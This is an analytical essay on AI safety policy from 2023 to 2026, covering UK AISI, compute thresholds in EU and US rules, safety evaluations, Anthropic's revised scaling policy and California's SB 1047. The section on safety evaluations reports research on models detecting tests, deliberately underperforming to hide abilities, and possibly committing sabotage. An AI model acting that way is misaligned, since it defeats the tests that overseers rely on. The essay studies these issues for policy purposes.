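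AISI has real capacity, with more than a hundred technical experts. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put the extra money in the October 2026 budget at £120 million. But AISI's work depends on other people's permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration at one point blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing leading American models. AISI had resumed testing by mid-October 2026, but Britain had no legal right to insist on it.

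In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the emphasis on expertise. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the government created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but thought laws without capable institutions would fail.

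The example counts against his policy more than for it, because the factory inspectors had a law to enforce and AISI, despite its expertise, does not. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, complained that the minister's plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even incident reporting, the most modest measure, was only under consideration, and she thought it might apply to operators of essential services rather than AI companies. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

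In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, reached much the same view as Polo. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models, any duty to report incidents and any power to stop a release. The MPs asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. They also want a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service (Society for Computers & Law, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

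A British law would be only a partial remedy because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but it couldn't overrule an American order to withhold a model, and a company might choose not to sell in Britain. A duty to report incidents that affect British users, or protection for whistleblowers in London offices, would depend much less on the American government. Ministers could have proposed either measure at any time in the past three years, since neither requires a scientific breakthrough.

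On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told MPs that AI was close to a "tipping point" at which it could develop itself with little or no human involvement. AISI had written to him about the growing risks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

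Burnham's proposals, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, include a cabinet committee on AI and an international "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies to agree in 2027. He wants people to be able to step in when an AI system goes wrong, developers to be open about risks, and independent experts to check the developers' work. The only legislation in the announcement was a cyber security bill already before Parliament.

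British policy since 2023 gives mixed evidence on whether officials will attend to a problem they can't solve. Sunak took up extinction risk when its best-known advocates were offering no remedy, which counts against Cairney's strong reading of Kingdon. But the attention didn't last, and The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites a *Financial Times* judgement that AI seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office. Commentators attributed his later change of mind to AISI's letter and to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI tools had enabled. The strong reading may still be partly right, although two changes of prime minister could also explain why the subject faded.

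### What moves legislators and voters

In a field experiment published in 2023, the American political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested how to interest legislators in AI. With the think tank The Future Society, they emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some received a story about AI, others expert information, and a control group a more general message. The emails also varied in whether they presented AI as an ethical or an economic matter. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for a webinar.

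Stories and expert information increased engagement by about the same amount. This result is useful because the participants were real legislators, or at least their staff, who didn't know they were in an experiment. But a click is a very small commitment, and the emails were sent before ChatGPT and weren't about extinction. The result suggests that in 2023, advocates with a vivid account of the danger weren't necessarily at a disadvantage against those with better evidence.

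In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and their colleagues tested 18 messages about AI risks on 1,063 Americans. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on these risks. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

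Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups. The claim in the paper's abstract that they came last "across all demographics" is therefore slightly too strong.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this explains reactions to AI. Respondents also had to compare messages with one another, so the results can show that extinction moved people less than jobs did, but not that it failed to move them. Nobody measured whether respondents later did anything. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw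 this as a reason for political action, so even messages about jobs may not win many campaigns.

They advise starting with harms that people recognise and directing the resulting pressure towards measures that might also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. They admit that a campaign could win age limits for chatbots and get no further. Some of these measures may also be poorly suited to catastrophic risks. For example, testing whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself won't show whether a model could evade its developers' control. But a legal right for auditors to examine the model, which Britain still lacks, would also apply to catastrophic risks.

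Warning of extinction seems to work better on politicians. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, credits three people at the campaign group ControlAI with using this warning to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. There was no comparison group, so another message might have worked as well. The essay also cites the Seismic Foundation as reporting that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60% in various polls, so the reported fall deserves little weight.

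Advocates also have to decide whether to mention a remedy. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested whether people doubt a problem when they dislike its solution. The samples were small, at 120 to 188 people. In the best-known experiment, participants read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise during this century, and a proposed policy. When the policy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise by at least the stated amount. When it relied on the free market, 55% did. Democrats' answers barely differed. In an experiment on violent burglaries, liberals who favoured gun control also played down the problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

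None of these experiments concerned AI. If the effect does extend to AI, proposing a pause or a licensing agency alongside a warning of extinction would lead some officials to doubt the risk, and the Center for AI Safety was shrewd to leave remedies out of its statement. But officials who accept such a warning have no proposed remedy to adopt, and are likely to pick whatever is already available, which in Britain was a taskforce.

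### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Gebru's reply to the pause letter grew into a broader objection that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms AI is already causing. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to Sunak before the Bletchley summit to complain that it had shut out the people most affected by AI. Harris made a related point in London, asking whether it isn't existential for an elderly man to lose his health care because of a faulty algorithm.

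Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, worries about shared, undramatic harms, such as the effect of machine-written content on journalism and on how people come to know things. She argues that regulators shouldn't ignore these harms just because they are more mundane than human extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, contend that treating superhuman AI as unavoidable shifts governance towards speculative long-term risks. They compared three manifestos, from a group that fears extinction, a technology investor who wants faster AI progress, and Gebru's institute. The manifestos can show what their writers want governments to do, but not whether governments did it.

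In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the objection. In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

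Evidence from the Swedish press also suggests that warnings of extinction did not crowd out other AI risks. Bruinsma and colleagues collected 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023, and coded whether each one stressed short-term risks, long-term risks or none. They found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, when warnings of extinction were most prominent. Their sample is small, and they call the findings preliminary.

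So the objection looks wrong about public opinion, and it looks weak on legislation too. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves note that critics of present harms influenced the EU's AI Act. In October 2026 Narayan boasted of having banned using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, while Britain has no comparable law on loss of control.

However, Hoes and Gilardi measured what people worry about just after reading a headline, and public worry is not limited the way an agency's staff and budget are. The critics have a better case about agencies. When ministers renamed AISI in 2025, they announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Britain's best-equipped public body for examining AI models therefore doesn't examine them for bias, one of the harms Gebru had warned about.

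## 2023 to 2026: safety tests and computing thresholds become rules

Any law on the most capable AI models has to specify which models it covers. Officials can't measure how dangerous a model is before a company has built it, so the governments that wrote binding rules in 2023 used the amount of computation that goes into training, which a company can estimate in advance. A company whose model crosses the threshold takes on extra duties. These usually involve safety evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do.

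Safety tests and computing thresholds were available when politicians wanted to act, unlike a licensing system or an enforceable pause. But nobody had shown that either reduced the risk.

### How a computing threshold works

Regulators count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A rule of thumb gives the total:

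training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, computers do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. As a rule of thumb, total training compute is therefore six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The European Commission (2025) devoted an annex of its guidelines to counting compute. One of its examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The rule gives about 7.5 × 10²² operations, the same as the Commission's figure.

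Companies can also calculate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the time their chips ran by the speed at which they were working. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, explains this method.

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order of October 2023 set one at 10²⁶. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its V4 models to compare them with both. It trained the larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens (DeepSeek, 2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion of them for each token, and the formula uses the smaller number.

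| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of EU line | Share of US line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's example | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 0.75% | 0.075% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 9.7% |

V4-Pro's estimated training compute is just under the EU threshold, but the estimate covers only pre-training, the first phase. If the later phases added about 3%, the model would be over the threshold. In those phases, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other subjects, then trained a single model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission includes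 the original model's compute when it assesses a distilled one, so the specialists' compute may count too. The published figures alone are not enough to determine whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold.

### Which models the line misses

DeepSeek says V4-Pro is three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning tests. V4-Flash used about a quarter of the EU's compute threshold but roughly matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning when DeepSeek let it work for longer before answering. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and V4-Flash did worse on factual knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks. The results suggest that a model can come close to the frontier without clearly crossing the threshold, though they don't show that either model is dangerous.

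The longer reasoning takes place at inference, when someone uses the finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU's AI Act nor the American order attached duties to computation at that stage. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference computation in any measure of a model's performance. A rule doing so would be hard to write, because users decide how much reasoning to pay for, often long after release, so a company can't report the total in advance.

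*Beyond Training* lists four ways to build a highly capable model below a computing threshold, taken from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can use more computing power for inference, fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, or expand an already trained model.

People who modify a published model mostly fall outside the rules too. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission assumes a modifier has become the model's provider only when the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For V4-Pro, whose parameters anyone can download, that threshold would be more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that.

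A small model built for one purpose, such as designing proteins, might also be hazardous. The American order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU's duties cover only general-purpose models, and Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that narrow models are exempt even when they use enough compute to meet the threshold.

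A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The American threshold is ten times the EU's, and at that rate compute grows tenfold in about 20 months. Many models above the EU threshold will soon be well behind the frontier.

### What a safety evaluation can establish

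A model that carries out a cyberattack in a simulation has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been asked in the wrong way. In the published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that these omissions had led it to badly underestimate its models.

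Negative results also cannot rule out a low success rate. If a model fails at a task 100 times in a row, its real success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts and could tell which ones had worked would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. This assumes that the attacker has only the testers' prompts and tools, and a determined attacker may find better ones.

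A model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge isn't necessarily dangerous in practice either, since making a weapon also requires materials and laboratory skill. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests alone don't show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and the trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

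Rules based on safety tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined that assumption in eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. Signs that the models could detect a test persisted after the researchers rewrote the prompts, which suggests that the models weren't just reacting to the format. The researchers could also change these signs by altering a model's internal activity. They concluded that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless the people making them specify which kind of awareness they measured.

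A model that notices a test may behave better than it normally would, or may hide an ability by performing badly on purpose. Noticing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to models that treat a prompt as a test of their capabilities. Such a model might answer a harmful request because it takes the request for an exam question. The paper warns that reducing awareness overall is not a reliable target, because different kinds of awareness affect behaviour differently.

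The problem is worse for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of ability, where a success still shows that the model has the ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company can't guarantee that it will always be able to show its models won't commit sabotage, partly because AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

### The American order and the European Act

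Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a company using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. The order did not require the model to pass those tests, which was sensible given how little passing a test can prove. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters, including those capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which could reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations in training.

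Congress hadn't passed an AI law, so Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which made the rule quick to adopt but easy to remove. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring regular reporting in September 2024 but never completed it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He had campaigned on repealing the order, which his party's platform called a hindrance to innovation, and the weaknesses of compute as a measure had little to do with his decision.

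The European Union put its threshold into legislation, which is much harder to undo. The AI Act, which also requires companies to mark AI-made content, entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches 10²⁵ operations or the provider expects it to. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

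The provider can contest the classification. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that the Commission can also classify a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its size or training data.

The negotiators had no agreed safety test, so they made evaluation a legal duty and left the details to a code of practice, which appeared in July 2025 and is much easier to revise than the Act. Companies don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused, but the legal duties apply to them anyway. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to enforce these duties by fining providers of general-purpose models.

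### The case for a rough line

Erben and colleagues recognize the threshold's weaknesses but defend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, not to judge how dangerous each one is. A company can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can in principle check the figure. Compute also tracks cost, so the rules apply to companies with a lot of money. Erben and colleagues think other available measures do worse on these points.

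This is a sensible use of a rough measure. If the Commission includes a model that poses little risk, the provider has to run some tests and write some reports, which costs little compared with training a model of that size. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, but the Commission can correct that by adding the model.

The defence works less well for the EU's current rule. The group of the 10 to 20 most advanced models changes, but the threshold stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission updates it, as the Act allows. The Commission also must know a model exists before it can add it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the compute that companies report, or whether they have disclosed every relevant training run. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing estimates from parameters with estimates from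 hardware, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters.

Regulators can use the EU's computing threshold to decide which companies to watch. This helps most when the danger comes from those companies, as would be the case if a leading laboratory lost control of its newest system. It helps little against someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model or builds a small one for biology. The EU has good reason to keep the threshold, provided that officials don't treat models below it as safe.

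### If-then commitments and the Seoul promises

Some companies had meanwhile adopted their own rules, based on a model's dangerous abilities rather than on compute. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, and to delay if those safeguards aren't ready. This appeals to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, because sceptics can expect that the condition will never be met.

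Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a given ability. The third level, ASL-3, is mainly for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It requires filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined.

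At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a similar promise to governments, and four more joined later. Each company would publish a framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model it couldn't keep below that level. The promise was voluntary, and the companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish. Early in 2026, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with such frameworks, including Anthropic. By that count, at least eight of the 20 signatories had none.

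Williams and Freund credit the frameworks with shaping the EU's code of practice and laws in California and New York, which require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The promise to stop has been less successful.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

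It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and that delay would last as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and its own are not yet as good. In April it added that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

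Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models had come close to danger thresholds without clearly crossing them, so it could not make a strong case to other companies or governments for acting together. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company alone might also be unable to provide the safeguards for the most dangerous models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security against theft by the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

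Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in a quote reprinted by Futurism. Williams and Freund describe a further worry that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

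These reasons don't all support dropping the pledge. Ambiguous test results are grounds for more caution, and Anthropic did apply safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Ambiguity does help explain why other companies didn't follow. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay. But Anthropic's decision rests mainly on a forecast about competition. The company fears that one developer will pause while the others race ahead without strong safeguards, but it concedes that this has not happened yet.

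Critics objected most to the broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their complaints. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He still thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, replied that he had never believed in the policy.

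Anthropic's defenders point out that the old policy had an escape clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that his writing on if-then commitments had always mentioned such clauses and was aimed at regulation. Mowshowitz answers that the clause applied only when a rival had crossed the threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross it first. He is right that this is a large change. Still, he would rather Anthropic announce the change openly than quietly breach the policy later. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, agree.

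Williams and Freund's more practical objection to the replacement is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Under version 3.0, it had to get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covered a highly capable model and left out important information. Since April, an independent trust that helps choose Anthropic's board has also been able to request a review. Sunak complained in 2023 that companies were marking their own homework, and the new policy only partly addresses that complaint. Williams and Freund also argue that, if competition really is the obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

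Anthropic's old pledge, like California's 1976 law on nuclear power plants, prohibited an activity until a remedy existed. Unlike the law, which covered every power company in the state, the pledge applied only to Anthropic, and the company's own leaders could change its terms.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

In July 2026 the EU delayed another part of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems. These systems include AI for hiring, credit decisions, education and policing, and AI in products such as medical devices. The duties require providers to manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and meet requirements for accuracy and security. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses and a year later for products.

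The Act describes these duties in general terms. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing harmonised standards that specify the duties in detail, and a company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. The standards were due by August 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, reported that they had been delayed until 2026, which left companies little or no time to use them before the duties began.

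On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that standards, specifications and guidelines had to be ready first, according to see.mv's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The proposal fitted her explanation, since the duties would start only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or suitable substitutes were available, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reports that duties for hiring, credit and similar uses would start within six months of that confirmation. The delay could therefore have been short, which suggests that the Commission was not only trying to please industry.

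Besides the missing standards, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, mentions delays in appointing the national authorities that would supervise companies. AlgeriaTech adds industry lobbying and worries about competitiveness. In mid-2025, large European companies had publicly asked for a pause. By March 2026 the postponement had wide support, and DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* (2026) records a vote in Parliament of 101 to 9.

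Missing standards don't have to delay rules. The Act's rules for general-purpose models started on time in August 2025 without any harmonised standards, because the Commission had a code of practice to offer instead. But only a few companies build the largest general-purpose models. A code negotiated with a few laboratories wouldn't have been enough for high-risk systems, because a great many firms, some of them small, make these systems, and outside assessors have to certify some of the products.

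The unfinished standards therefore probably made some delay unavoidable, but they don't account for all of it. The final law, which entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for products. If the standards had arrived by the end of 2026, the Commission's six-month formula would have started the first group of duties around the middle of 2027. On that estimate, about 11 of the 16 months of delay come from the standards, and the other five from a preference for fixed dates and pressure for more time. This is rough, since the standards could slip again. The law no longer ties the duties to the standards, so companies will have to comply from December 2027 even if the standards aren't ready.

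## 2024 to 2026: US states move from safety guarantees to disclosure and audits

In February 2024, eighteen months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill to make AI developers responsible for preventing catastrophes. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that the first version would have required developers to adopt a list of safeguards unless they could make a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it reasonably believed that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, even after later modifications.

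Given the limits of safety tests, few developers could have made such a determination about a very capable model with much confidence. Legislators dropped the determination before the final votes and instead required reasonable care, the standard in ordinary negligence cases. States that have legislated since then have required less. They make developers publish their safety plans, and Illinois will also make them pay an outside auditor to check that they follow those plans.

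### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that, with little supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

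Before training, a developer needed protection against theft, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so nobody had to recall a model that others had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

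Under Wiener's bill, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. A senior executive would also have signed an annual statement assessing, among other things, the risk that the bill's main remedy, the protocol, might not be enough even if followed.

Companies could have put most of this in place, but they had no agreed way to tell when a risk was unreasonable. The bill partly filled this gap by letting a court consider whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of developers with similarly powerful models. Judges do something similar when they ask whether a surgeon followed normal practice. Such a comparison doesn't help much if normal practice is bad, although the bill did not make it conclusive.

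The state attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation. If the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing had cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

### Objections to the danger and to the bill

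The final votes on the bill were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Center for AI Safety had kept remedies out of its statement on extinction, but its political arm co-sponsored the bill. Bengio, Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

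OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Only some of the opponents doubted the danger. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the critics. He has long argued that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and that developers can manage them as the technology gradually improves.

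Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected mainly to the remedy, arguing that it would deter developers from sharing their models openly and hold back academic research. OpenAI wanted Congress to set the rules, an objection that would have applied to any state bill, however well designed. Officials could accept either objection and still look for a better remedy, which they would have no reason to do if they rejected the danger.

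### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he still agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also thought California might have to act alone if Congress didn't.

He objected to the bill's remedy, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He feared this would give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where a system was used and whether the system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted any solution to draw on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

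In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom had contradicted himself. Newsom had written that companies must adopt safety protocols, but the bill's main requirement was that anyone who spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow one. Mowshowitz is right about the protocols, though he plays down the fines and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, both of which mattered a great deal to the companies.

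A year later Newsom signed a law with the same weaknesses. It too has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, and its requirements depend no more on where a system is used than the vetoed bill's did. The veto message may not have given his real reasons, since he was also under heavy pressure from companies in his state. He may also have found a rough threshold much more tolerable when crossing it means publishing documents than when it decides which models a developer may not release.

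### How much evidence to require

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other researchers would help California design guardrails. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quoted him as saying the work would include a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. Li led the resulting working group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Rishi Bommasani, also of Stanford, was one of the lead writers of the group's report.

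Bommasani, Li and colleagues set out the thinking behind this approach in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce more evidence. They say governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

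Several of the same people had made a similar appeal in 2024, and Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell answered it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but think governments neglect certain risks when they require a lot of it before regulating. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. Researchers can also document harms that are easy to measure or have happened before more readily than an unprecedented catastrophe. The paper notes that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

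The two sides want many of the same things. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell say regulation's first aim should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they list 15 measures for doing so, including incident reports and whistleblower protection. The two sides disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is still thin, particularly whether they should restrain companies.

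The International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts led by Bengio published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report's account of this dilemma in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators.

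A safety measure is unnecessary if the danger wasn't real, and ineffective if the danger was real but the measure didn't reduce it. Research into what AI systems can do helps show whether a measure is necessary, but provides little evidence of whether it is effective. Newsom asked for an analysis of capabilities, from which he would have learned more about the danger he already accepted than about whether audits or shutdown plans work.

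New evidence may not settle the argument about the danger either. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI on a popular technology podcast. Of more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, 82% reached contradictory conclusions. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but rarely about current facts. LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the state of the technology and that extinction was unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts, let alone of legislators, but if officials disagree for the same reasons, better measurement of today's models will change fewer minds than Newsom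 assumed in his request.

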